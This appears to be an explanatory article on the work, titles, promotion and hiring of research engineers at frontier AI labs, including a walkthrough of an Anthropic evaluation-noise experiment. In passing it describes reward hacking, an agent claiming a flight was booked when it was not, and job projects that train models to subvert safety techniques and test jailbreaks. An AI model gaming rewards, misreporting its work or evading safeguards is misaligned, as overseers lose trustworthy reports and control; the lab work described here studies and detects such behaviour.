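# Research Engineers at Frontier AI Labs and Their Part in Safety Work

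## What research engineers do at a frontier AI lab

A research engineer builds and runs the software, experiments and training systems that artificial intelligence (AI) research depends on, and often helps design the research. Many work at frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) describes typical duties based on public job descriptions from these and other companies. Research engineers turn ideas from papers into running code, set up large training runs, maintain the shared code for models and build tools for other researchers. They typically do not need a PhD. Job descriptions can be aspirational, as Piskala admits, and titles differ from lab to lab.

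### How labs make and test models

Most of the work concerns large language models, which labs train in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast and varied body of data. The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model's scores then guide further training of the main model.

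In Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Reward Models Training*, a single engineer is responsible for that whole chain, from taking in the feedback to deploying the reward model. A well-known weakness of the chain is that the main model can learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which engineers call a reward hack. Another Anthropic posting, *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform*, lists building automatic detectors for reward hacks as a sample project.

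An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The software that runs it, called the harness, gives the model instructions and tools, runs many tasks at once and records every step. A grader then scores the attempt. Anthropic distinguishes between the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, and the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, an agent that books flights may write "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

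Labs do all this with two aims. Capabilities work is mainly meant to make models able to do more, or to do it faster or at lower cost. For example, the engineer in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Discovery* role builds infrastructure for an "AI scientist". Safety-relevant work lowers the chance or the harm of dangerous model behaviour or misuse, whichever team does it. The two share many tools and methods. In describing its *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* role, Anthropic says that its post-training improves capabilities, alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) and safety, so an engineer who makes that process faster or more reliable probably helps all three.

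### One experiment from question to result

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives an unusually full account of an ordinary experiment. A team wanted to score Claude, the company's model, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of how well models work as agents. The model acts over many steps in a working computer environment, where it writes programs, installs software and runs tests. A few percentage points often separate the top models on tests like this, and companies increasingly use the scores when they choose which model to deploy.

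Research engineers start with code, either the harness that runs a test or the change that a training experiment will study, such as a variant of the transformer, the standard design for language models. AI agents now write much of this code, and the posting *Research Engineer, Takeoff Intel* lists reviewing and supervising it as a normal part of the job. Running hundreds of test attempts in parallel without losing any is an engineering problem, while deciding what counts as success is a research problem. For example, a grader that read only the transcript would pass an agent that said it had booked a flight but hadn't.

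Research engineers also prepare data. Terminal-Bench came with its tasks ready made, but an engineer who builds an evaluation from scratch has to define the task, assemble the dataset and check the scoring against known results, which is one of the sample projects in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*. Data work for training can be as simple as putting Wikipedia into a format that models can easily use, an example from Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*. Besides the engineering needed to process that much text, data work takes research judgement about whether the data can answer the question, which test designers often get wrong. OpenAI audited a coding test named SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). OpenAI relies on capability measurements when it makes decisions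 about deployment and safety, so a bad test can distort those decisions as well as leaderboard rankings.

Next the engineer has to get the job running on the machines. Anthropic's team used a cluster, a large group of networked computers, and gave each attempt its own container, a sealed-off environment with a set share of memory and processing power. Even well-funded labs have difficulty with this step. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 problems in the test SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini.

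A training job is harder to place because it may need thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, working in step. In the OpenAI podcast episode *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*, Greg Steinbrecher of the company's Workload Systems team said that with a new network technology, individual users no longer have to worry about whether their jobs will fail or how the system has scheduled them. Teams often try an idea on small models first, and the main research judgement at this step is whether a small result is likely to hold at full scale.

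In Anthropic's first runs of Terminal-Bench, the scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The cause was how the team's system set resource limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, but the software that runs containers takes both a guaranteed amount and a limit at which it kills the container. The team's system used the recommended amount for both, so a momentary spike in memory could end an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The official leaderboard ran on a more lenient system that let containers exceed their allowance temporarily.

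Finding this took knowledge of container software, and recognizing the bigger question of how much the machines alone can change a score took research taste. Researchers use that term for the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth the time and computing power.

That fault at least produced visible errors, but bugs in training can be much harder to notice. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that publishes freely available models, trained one named SmolLM3. After a trillion tokens, the model was performing worse than the team expected. They had split it across several chips and, as *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains, given every chip the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values, when each chip needed its own. They had to restart the whole run. Trial experiments and debugging for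 SmolLM3 used more than 160,000 GPU-hours, over half as many as the final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*.

SmolLM3, with only 3 billion parameters, is tiny by frontier standards, but OpenAI had similar trouble with its very large GPT-4.5. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* recounts how a rare fault in a basic summation operation caused silent errors, which engineers needed extensive debugging to isolate.

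Once Anthropic's team understood its own bug, it measured the effect by running Terminal-Bench under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit, with the same model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The model's scores barely changed up to the threefold setting, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. The difference in scores had a p-value of 0.40, meaning that if the extra resources had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 40% of the time.

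Beyond the threefold setting, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every rescued attempt had succeeded, that would account for less than half of the rise. The rest came from the model using approaches that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with generous memory, but under tight limits the container runs out of memory before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The success rate differed by 6 percentage points between the strictest and loosest settings, more than the margin that often separates leading models.

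The team then repeated the experiment with other Anthropic models and found effects in the same direction but of varying size. It did not rigorously test other companies' models. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points, plausibly because those tasks need less memory. Repeats matter because agents' scores vary even when the setup stays the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could shift by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. An engineer can make repeats easier to run, but the number needed depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect.

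Finally, research engineers write up the results. In Anthropic's write-up, Gian Segato recommended that test designers specify the guaranteed amount and the kill limit separately, and that readers be sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points until they know that the setups matched. He also reported the team's observation that scores seemed to drift with the time of day, but only as an anecdote, because nobody had measured it properly.

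### Why engineering became central

Experiments like this one were rare in AI safety before about 2020. In *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021), Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, asked a mailing list for people who could write pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that its maintainers must review) for major machine-learning libraries, "as this is what all our research reduces to". Jones gave the reasons in a longer pitch.

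OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and how well it did, and at how many tasks, was surprising. It might already have some of the problems people feared in future systems. Safety researchers, who until then could only predict what might go wrong, could now run experiments on a real model. But the experiments needed a lot of custom software, in projects of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had invested in learning to build it. Jones wrote that engineers were Anthropic's bottleneck, though it would have liked more researchers and operations staff too.

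Jones contrasted this with an older arrangement, in which researchers built a prototype and handed it to engineers to clean up. At the new scale, the prototype itself needed serious engineering. The GPT-3 paper lists two engineers first among its authors, and one of Anthropic's purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs on different machines call one another.

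The pitch included a two-part test that engineers could apply to themselves. With a few weeks' work, they should be able to write a new feature for a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch, or fix a serious bug in it, well enough for the maintainers to accept the change. They should also have a nuanced view of AI and the future. One reader complained that "great engineer" was vague, and Jones replied that attempts to define it precisely had focused on details and missed the larger point. As a recruiting pitch, it is good evidence only of what one new lab felt it lacked in 2021. People in the field have since described the bottleneck differently.

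The technical part of the argument has held up better. Models kept growing, and the old systems needed changes to train them. The online notes *GPT-4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same stack of software and hardware as GPT-4.

Scale also creates problems that have both an engineering solution and a machine-learning solution. When many chips train one model, they must regularly combine the updates each has computed, which takes time. A team can speed up the communication between chips, or change the learning algorithm so that the chips update less often and correct for the difference. Piskala takes this example from the research engineer Akihiro Matsukawa, who argued in 2019 that research engineers are valuable because they can weigh such options against each other.

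### The main kinds of research engineer

Anthropic's job postings show how one lab divides the work, though other labs may divide it differently. Pretraining engineers keep the biggest training runs going. *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* lists tasks such as tracing a fault that could lie anywhere from the hardware to the way the model is learning. The company is looking for people who want to split their time about evenly between research and engineering, and who will answer calls on evenings and weekends when a model launches. The role in *Research Engineer, Pre-training* is closer to research, with projects such as comparing how efficiently different transformers use computing power.

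Post-training engineers turn the pretrained model into the Claude that customers use. A typical task is making a research team's new technique work reliably on a production model. Performance engineers work closer to the chips. The engineer described in Anthropic's job listing *Performance Engineer, GPU* (2025) might write a kernel, a small program that runs directly on a GPU, for a new number format that stores the model's parameters with fewer digits.

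Evaluations engineers run hundreds of tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Sometimes the scores look strange, and the engineer has only hours to work out whether the cause is the model, the harness, the data or the infrastructure. The problem is the same as with Terminal-Bench, but here an expensive training run is in progress.

Interpretability engineers support the study of what happens inside a model. Among other tasks, they build systems that let researchers alter a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Anthropic now uses interpretability research in safety audits of its frontier models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* says that engineering and infrastructure "have become a bottleneck" for the interpretability team. Much of the skill carries over from other jobs, since training the team's analysis tools looks a lot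 like pretraining.

Research tools engineers build software that their colleagues use everyday, such as a platform for launching, monitoring and analysing experiments. Anthropic's *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools* role requires no experience of machine learning or research, and its title does not include "research engineer". Even so, the company lists it under AI Research & Engineering, the same heading as its pretraining work.

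## How labs separate engineers from scientists, and how both are promoted

A research scientist is a technical employee whom a lab hires mainly to choose research questions and produce new methods or findings. At some labs, scientists usually have PhDs. The distinction between scientists and research engineers can be unclear because a job title can reflect any of five things: who picks the research question, who is responsible for the code, what degree a person has, who gets credit on papers, and who has the higher rank or pay. The same person often fits the scientist title by some of these criteria and the engineer title by others.

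Frontier labs differ in whether their job titles separate engineers from scientists. Google DeepMind advertises separate jobs for the two. Anthropic gives all its technical employees the title "member of technical staff". OpenAI also uses that title, but it advertises some openings as "Research Engineer / Research Scientist", with one description for both.

### Separate tracks at Google DeepMind

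Google DeepMind asks scientists for evidence of research and engineers for experience of building software. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Language, DeepMind* (2026) requires a PhD or equivalent practical experience, and at least one paper submitted to a conference, journal or public repository. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and three years' work in software or machine learning. It does not mention papers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

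The difference is larger at senior level. Google DeepMind's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) requires two years of leading a research agenda but lists coding experience only as a preference. Other scientists there have to code, since *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning* calls for strong implementation skills and evidence of running experiments from start to finish. Engineers also do research, and the AGI safety posting lists work on new alignment methods among their duties.

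Job postings rarely make clear who may lead a project, but DeepMind's safety staff addressed this in a May 2022 recruiting post, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment*. The post described the boundaries between roles as blurry. Scientists needed more research experience and more papers, software engineers needed to be better at building large-scale software, and research engineers came in between. Research engineers could propose and lead projects "if capable", and one had recently been the last author on a paper, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the senior person who supervised the work.

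In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Rohin Shah (2025) wrote that members of the combined safety team could mostly work on what they liked, as long as they persuaded him that the project had a decent chance of helping and found enough collaborators. But managers assigned more of the tasks for work on Google DeepMind's safety framework. Shah did not expect engineers to have a PhD, and scientists did not need one if they showed comparable research skill.

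The team has since stopped describing its jobs as two separate roles. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that they think of the role as "member of technical staff", though some people have more of an engineer's or a scientist's "flavour". The company still uses separate formal titles. Google DeepMind's posting for the team that month was titled "Research Engineer" but offered positions as "both Research Scientists and Software Engineers", so an applicant could be hired under a different title from the one advertised.

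### The dispute over DeepMind's research engineers

In April 2022, before DeepMind merged with Google Brain, an online discussion began about whether DeepMind limited its research engineers more than other labs did. Buck Shlegeris, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, said that, as he understood it, DeepMind did not hire scientists without PhDs and restricted what engineers could do. Shah, who already worked on safety at DeepMind, replied that the claim about PhDs was basically true, although the formal requirement allowed for equivalent experience. He disagreed that engineers were restricted and said he could name two research engineers in safety who were leading research projects at the time.

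DeepMind had separate career ladders for engineers and scientists, with different expectations for each. Elizabeth Barnes, who had worked there, knew of engineers who found it difficult to lead projects because of their title. She also knew of someone without a PhD who left Google Brain partly because it was restrictive and went on to lead a team at a rival lab. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, pointed out that DeepMind could let engineers lead projects and still restrict them more than OpenAI, which made no official distinction between engineers and scientists.

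Shah thought that career ladders mattered less than research experience. Scientists usually had more of it, so he thought they would lead most projects even at a lab with a single title. He expected the same pattern at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Shah's two examples show that engineers could lead safety projects at DeepMind, but not how hard it was for them to get that far or how engineers fared outside safety. Barnes's cases suggest that it was hard for some, but they are anonymous, and she said her own bad experiences at DeepMind might have had another cause. Settling the question would require comparing people with similar experience but different titles, and DeepMind has published no such comparison.

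### One title for everyone

OpenAI adopted a single job title to avoid this kind of division. Bob McGrew, its former head of research, explained the choice in *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a June 2025 episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast. The job title existed before McGrew joined the company, and he believed it was the idea of Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders.

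Many of OpenAI's founders came from Google Brain, where, as McGrew described it, people with PhDs were researchers and software engineers handled data and implementation. He thought this was bad for the research, because researchers felt they couldn't work on the code themselves and so never understood how the systems affected their work. He contrasted them with Alec Radford, one of OpenAI's best-known researchers, who wrote his own software for collecting data and looked closely at the data to see what was possible. The shared title also put people without PhDs, including Radford, on a more equal footing. McGrew said many of them learned to do research at OpenAI.

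McGrew described what the company's leaders wanted and gave no evidence on how well it worked. Employees who share a title can still defer to colleagues with PhDs.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, also uses "member of technical staff", but its job postings use titles such as "Research Engineer". In 2021, Jones's *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* explained that the people Anthropic likes tend to describe themselves in those words. The company had no hard distinction between researchers and engineers, and some of its purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves (graphs of a model's progress during training) and testing variants of a model's design. Jones also thought that the older division of labour harmed recruitment because it led engineers to apply for research positions, where they did worse because labs judged them on things other than their strengths.

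Anthropic's degree requirement is low even for experienced people. Its *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team* role requires a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. According to a 2023 version of the company's careers page, quoted by Piskala, all its papers have engineers among their authors, often as first author.

Anthropic does not seem to have published a rule about who may lead a project, but it says in its job posting that it works as one team on a few large research efforts. If so, most employees must be working on questions somebody else chose, whether they think of themselves as engineers or scientists.

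### Joint postings at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* is an opening on the team that shapes ChatGPT's personality. The posting lists one set of duties and one pay range for both titles. The person hired will do research, build evaluations and training pipelines, and develop new post-training methods. Candidates need research experience and must be willing to debug large codebases, but the posting doesn't specify a degree. It doesn't explain how the two titles differ, who decides on projects or how the team assigns credit for papers.

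OpenAI also advertises for plain "researchers". The team in its *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality* listing decides what the next generation of agents should be able to do, builds the training signal that teaches those abilities, and runs the experiments. It is hard to tell from the two descriptions which job involves more engineering.

In the 2022 discussion, Barnes said she was not aware of the engineer title making it harder to lead a project at OpenAI. That is one person's impression, but it fits McGrew's account.

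### When the title and the work don't match

The first author of a paper is usually the person who did most of the work. The two engineers who head the GPT-3 paper clearly didn't lose credit because of their job title. But their position doesn't show that they picked the research question, because GPT-3 took so much engineering that building it alone might have earned them first place. The DeepMind engineer who was a last author is a better example of an engineer directing research, although that is only one paper.

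Engineers without PhDs who lead safety projects are harder to document. Shah did not say whether his two project leaders had PhDs. In *FAQ*, his career advice for alignment researchers, Shah (2021) wrote that research leads typically have a PhD, but he listed several who don't. The best-known person in AI safety without one is probably Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. According to *AI safety researcher career review*, Olah has no undergraduate degree either, and started doing machine-learning research independently before getting an internship at Google Brain. His career shows that a lab can overlook a missing degree, but because he is usually thought of as a researcher, it is weaker evidence about whether a lab will let someone it hired as an engineer set the direction. DeepMind's scientist postings include the phrase "or equivalent practical experience", which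 also suggests that labs will waive the degree for someone who already has a research record.

The reverse case is a scientist who mostly writes infrastructure. Piskala cites a new research scientist at Meta whose interview was essentially a standard software engineering interview. The job mainly involved writing backend code and tools, and was closer to that of a mid-level software engineer. The position was for people with PhDs, so the title in this case reflected the degree rather than the work.

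Scientists don't always choose their own questions either. In one posting for a research scientist, Google DeepMind sought recent graduates willing to work with senior researchers on "established high-value projects". A new scientist in that job might have less say over the research than an experienced engineer on Shah's team.

Huyen's *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, part of an older guide to machine-learning interviews, calls the different titles "mainly a product of bureaucracy". On some teams the work is the same, but scientists are supposed to have more academic standing and often earn more. Huyen mentions a candidate who chose a startup over a large technology company because the startup offered the title of research scientist rather than research engineer. OpenAI's joint posting gives one pay range for both titles, which shows that pay need not depend on the title, though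 the range is wide enough that scientists and engineers could still be paid differently.

### Have the two roles merged?

In a January 2026 paper, Piskala argues that the old boundary between research and engineering has largely dissolved because the scale of modern models requires both kinds of knowledge at once. He places research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists (a title that Amazon and Microsoft use for people who bring research into products) and machine-learning engineers on a single spectrum.

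His evidence comes mostly from what companies write when hiring. OpenAI has asked research engineers to help build the science behind its algorithms as well as write bug-free code. DeepMind has asked for research engineers who are skilled at designing algorithms. Amazon expects its applied scientists to write software and help put it into production.

This is decent evidence that labs want people with both sets of skills, but much weaker evidence about how they divide the work. A lab can require its scientists to code and still let only scientists choose the questions. The sample is also small. The DeepMind material comes from an advertisement for a research engineer working on sustainability, and the Anthropic quotations come from that 2023 careers page. Piskala relies on Huyen's guide for the claim that scientists and engineers can contribute equally to papers, but Huyen made that claim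 only about some teams.

Piskala's table of responsibilities still separates the two roles. Proposing new algorithms, designing experiments and publishing are core parts of the scientist's role. Engineers design experiments "with team" and are "sometimes" co-authors, while good software practice is a core part of their role and varies among scientists. Piskala also suggests that companies may judge researchers on papers or patents and engineers on reliability and code quality. If so, two people doing similar work could need different achievements to get promoted. The table supports the claim that skills have converged more than responsibilities, but this is narrower than the paper's main claim.

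Piskala concludes that blurring the boundary has given labs a competitive advantage, but acknowledges that he did not compare results between organisations. Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs, for example by matching job titles to project leads, code changes and places on author lists. He names internal career ladders as a priority for future work.

### Levels and promotion

Large technology companies usually divide each job into levels. An engineer can rise to senior engineer and then to staff engineer, who often guides technical work across several teams without managing anyone. This use of "staff" is unrelated to the title "member of technical staff", which applies to people at every level. Frontier labs have levels too, but they do not appear to publish the full list or the requirements for promotion. The public information comes mainly from job postings.

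In its posting for a staff research engineer, Anthropic asks for at least eight years of machine-learning research experience and lists published research only as an extra that strong candidates may have. The company therefore hires into a hierarchy even though it uses a single title.

Even with separate tracks, levels are still hard to tell from job titles. Google DeepMind puts "senior" in the title of some scientist jobs, but it uses plain "Research Engineer" for jobs that require very different amounts of experience. The AGI safety job requires three years' experience, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) requires five years of software development, and *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering, DeepMind* (2026) requires eight years in machine-learning engineering or large-scale software.

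Where the tracks are separate, an engineer who wants to become a scientist has to switch tracks. DeepMind hasn't published its criteria for switching, but judging by its scientist postings, an engineer would need papers and, for senior jobs, experience leading a research agenda. An engineer who gets to lead projects can build that record more easily than one who only carries out other people's ideas.

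In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (March 2024), the safety researcher Adam Gleave argued that engineering jobs at industry labs have a serious drawback for people who want to lead research. Because these labs often set their agendas from the top, engineers get little practice at coming up with research ideas and judging them, though they learn to run experiments faster than they would in a PhD. Gleave wrote that the ability to generate and judge ideas typically takes about five years to develop. He also observed that most research leads at these labs have PhDs, which fits his argument but would also be true if labs simply preferred to promote people with PhDs.

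Some readers disagreed. One thought that five years as a research engineer taught research skills about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better, but vaguely sensed that DeepMind was a worse place for this than OpenAI or Anthropic. Another, who had joined OpenAI with a mainly engineering background and no undergraduate degree, had spent substantial time on their own research directions, with guidance from a manager and other researchers, but warned that their case was unusual. It is hard to know how unusual, because the labs don't seem to publish how many engineers move into research.

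At Anthropic and OpenAI, an engineer can start doing a scientist's work without a change of title. This removes a formal obstacle, but papers may then be the only evidence of the change on the engineer's CV.

Management is a different route, and it can bring more influence over research than a scientist's title does. Shah guessed in 2025 that his own views drove about half of his team's priorities, through a mix of formal authority, persuasion and other people's deference. He called the figure "completely made up", but it suggests how much a manager can matter even on a team whose members choose their own projects. Google DeepMind prefers candidates for its senior scientist job who have spent a year leading research efforts and influencing other researchers, which a person can do without managing anyone.

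Outsiders can't learn most of this from a flat title. A "member of technical staff" could be a recent graduate or someone who runs a major project, and might mainly write infrastructure or mainly design experiments. Because the title gives neither the team nor the kind of work, it is hard to count a lab's safety engineers from public profiles. OpenAI uses a similar title outside its technical teams, where one recruiter is a "Member of People Staff" (her biography gives her actual job, sourcer). Colleagues presumably know who makes the decisions, and if Shah is right about experience, they are often the people who would have been scientists under the old system.

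## What skills labs advertise for, and how many people they hire

Job postings give a fair idea of what skills a lab wants and what kinds of staff it is trying to add, because the lab has to describe the work well enough for the right people to apply. Outsiders can learn very little from a job title such as "member of technical staff". Postings are a poor guide to how many people a lab employs, and a worse one to how many of those people work on safety.

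### Safety and capabilities postings compared

The safety jobs open in January 2026 included Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, on a team that studies the risks from powerful future models. Anthropic was also hiring for Discovery, the capabilities team that wants to build an AI scientist. In August, OpenAI had an opening on its Personality and Model Behavior team, which is harder to classify. Getting ChatGPT to respond thoughtfully could count as safety-relevant, but the team also tailors the product to each user, and its ideal candidate is passionate about "product-driven research".

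| | Anthropic, Alignment Science | Anthropic, Discovery | OpenAI, Personality and Model Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering skills | Significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering | At least six years in infrastructure engineering, with expertise in large systems that run across many machines | Strong machine-learning engineering, knowledge of how to train models, willingness to debug large codebases |
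| Research experience | Some experience of contributing to empirical AI research; papers are a bonus | Experience of helping researchers scale up their ideas | Research experience, especially in reinforcement learning and reward modelling |
| Safety knowledge | "Some familiarity" with technical safety research | None listed | None listed |
| Degree | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | None listed |
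| Sample projects | Train models to subvert the team's own safety techniques; test debate between models; build tools to evaluate jailbreaks | Build systems to train and run an AI scientist; measure progress towards it; build sealed-off environments for long tasks | Study personality using synthetic data and reinforcement learning; build evaluations; invent post-training methods |

Only the alignment posting mentions safety knowledge, and it sets a low bar of "some familiarity." That could describe someone who has read a few of the team's blog posts or someone who has spent a year on the subject, so in practice the interviewers must decide what is enough. Papers help, but one on machine learning or language processing counts as much as one on safety. Anthropic lists "education credentials" among the things candidates need not have, although it asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience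 in the standard text further down the page.

The sample projects suggest why Anthropic can ask for so little. In one, the engineer trains a language model to get round the team's safety techniques and measures how often it succeeds. In another, the engineer runs reinforcement learning with several models at once for debate, in which models argue for different answers in front of a judge. Debate is a proposed way of supervising models on questions too hard for people to check directly. In a third, the engineer builds tools to test jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Somebody on the team has to know why these experiments matter and which results would be worrying, but the engineer writing the training code mainly needs to be good at training models and can learn the rest from colleagues.

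Discovery is looking for a more specialised engineer, and probably a more senior one. Its base salary starts at $340,000, the top of the alignment job's range. Experience of reinforcement learning is a bonus for both jobs. Experience with Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, is a bonus for the alignment job and one of the main qualifications for Discovery. A Discovery engineer could probably take over much of an alignment team's infrastructure, but someone who only just qualified for the alignment job would find it harder to move to Discovery.

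OpenAI's ideal candidate looks more like Anthropic's alignment candidate, since both would spend their days on training experiments, evaluations and shared code. In these three cases, the requirements depend more on how much of the job is infrastructure than on whether the job is about safety. That may not hold generally, because the clearest capabilities job of the three is also an infrastructure job. A fairer test would compare research-heavy jobs in safety and capabilities. Google DeepMind's posting for its AGI safety team, which asks for engineering experience but not papers, gives the pattern some support.

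Anthropic asks its alignment candidates to care about the impacts of AI, prefer fast-moving group projects to long solo ones, and pick up slack outside their job description. The Discovery list doesn't mention AI's impacts. Applicants can easily claim to care about them, though, so the written requirement excludes few applicants. Safety teams therefore have to compete for engineers with every other team that trains models.

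### What the openings are for

Research roles of any kind are now a small share of the jobs Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the labs' open roles in early March 2026 by category for the research group Epoch AI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales-related roles had become the largest category at both companies, rising over the previous year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

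Some of those sales-related jobs are quite technical. Both companies advertise for engineers to help customers fit AI into their businesses, under titles such as "Forward Deployed Engineer" and "Solutions Architect". Over the year, this work's share of openings rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. By March, OpenAI had more than twice as many openings for helping customers adopt AI as for research.

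Other openings show what kinds of engineers the labs needed. OpenAI had 21 roles in designing its own chips, 15 for a consumer device and seven in robotics. Google DeepMind had nine in robotics. Anthropic wasn't developing chips and had no chip design roles, but it wanted people to oversee the data centres that outside firms build for it. Anthropic and OpenAI were also hiring for reinforcement learning. One Anthropic team builds environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and gets scored, and another makes very realistic ones for training agents on long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers to develop ways for models to learn from simulators or by playing against themselves.

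The research share of jobs can differ from the share for research engineers because people classify some openings differently. For example, one research engineer role for OpenAI's device involved getting transformer models to run on the device itself, which could be counted as either research or hardware.

A second count shows how much the results depend on how openings are sorted. The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, undated but probably from around the end of 2025, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to sort the openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sales made up about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, well above Epoch's figures for March. The article's sales category included marketing and partnerships, which may explain some of the gap.

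The two counts are even further apart on research at OpenAI. The newsletter's writer found only seven research postings there and wondered whether the teams were full, OpenAI was recruiting privately, or it now cared more about shipping products. Denain and Hutcheson put the 21 chip roles at 3% of OpenAI's listings, which implies about 700 listings in all, and research at 7%, or about 50 openings. The newsletter's count had no hardware and chip openings at OpenAI, and only Google DeepMind had any. OpenAI may have posted many new jobs between the two counts, but the agent could also have put some jobs in the wrong category.

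The newsletter's writer put research at 36% of Google DeepMind's openings and sales at 6%. According to both articles, Google sells and distributes DeepMind's models, so DeepMind needs few sales staff of its own. That explains only a little of the difference between the labs in research's share of openings. If sales roles were excluded at each lab, research would be about 38% of openings at Google DeepMind, 17% at Anthropic and 10% at OpenAI, although these percentages mix two counts with different categories. Google may also provide other staff, such as lawyers and data-centre engineers, whom the other two labs have to hire themselves.

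### Why openings are a poor measure of hiring

Denain and Hutcheson warn that job openings show which roles a company is trying to fill, but nothing about its current staff. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. A company might hire one person, ten people or nobody through a single "Research Engineer" listing.

Research's share of openings can also fall while the number of research openings rises. For example, a lab might have 100 openings, with 20 in research and 17 in sales, and a year later have 300, with 36 in research and 93 in sales. Research would have fallen from 20% of openings to 12%, and sales would have risen from 17% to 31%, but the lab would be trying to fill 80% more research jobs. The sales percentages and the final research percentage are Anthropic's real figures, and the other numbers are invented. Denain and Hutcheson don't give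 research's share a year earlier. It may well have fallen, since other categories must have lost the 14 points that sales gained, but that wouldn't show that Anthropic was hiring fewer researchers.

Some adverts also stay up for years. According to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), OpenAI's oldest open listing on 21 August 2026 was "Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training", at 3.2 years. "Researcher, Alignment" had been open for 2.0 years, and the ten oldest listings had all been open for at least 1.8. FirstIn is a job-alert service that keeps its own archive of public job boards, so these ages depend on the accuracy of its records and of the opening dates on the boards.

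A listing's age doesn't show why it is still up. FirstIn attributes long-running adverts to a high standard, the wrong pay or nobody accepting offers. If so, the two safety listings would be evidence that OpenAI can't find enough safety researchers. But a lab that always wants more people of a certain kind might also leave one advert up permanently and hire from it repeatedly. Most of the other old listings are for ordinary software, data and security engineers, so slow hiring, if that is the cause, isn't peculiar to safety.

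By FirstIn's dates, the old alignment listing had been up since about August 2024. That also casts doubt on the newsletter writer's conclusion that OpenAI had an alignment team but wasn't publicly hiring for it. OpenAI could have taken the listing down for a while, or Claude Code could have filed it under another heading.

Counting adverts on a single day overstates hiring for jobs that take longer to fill. If a lab posts ten research jobs and ten sales jobs every month, hires one person for each, and takes six months to fill a research job but two to fill a sales job, its careers page will show 60 research openings and 20 sales openings, although it is hiring equal numbers. Permanent adverts can understate hiring, because a listing that brings in 30 engineers still counts as one opening. Nobody outside the lab can correct for either problem without knowing how many people each listing brings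 in.

OpenAI's hiring plans suggest that some listings bring in several people. In March, Tetley (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. That would take at least 3,500 hires in a little over nine months, or five for each of the roughly 700 openings at the time. The real ratio is probably lower, because OpenAI will have posted new jobs during those months, but its older listings do not seem to have been replaced very quickly.

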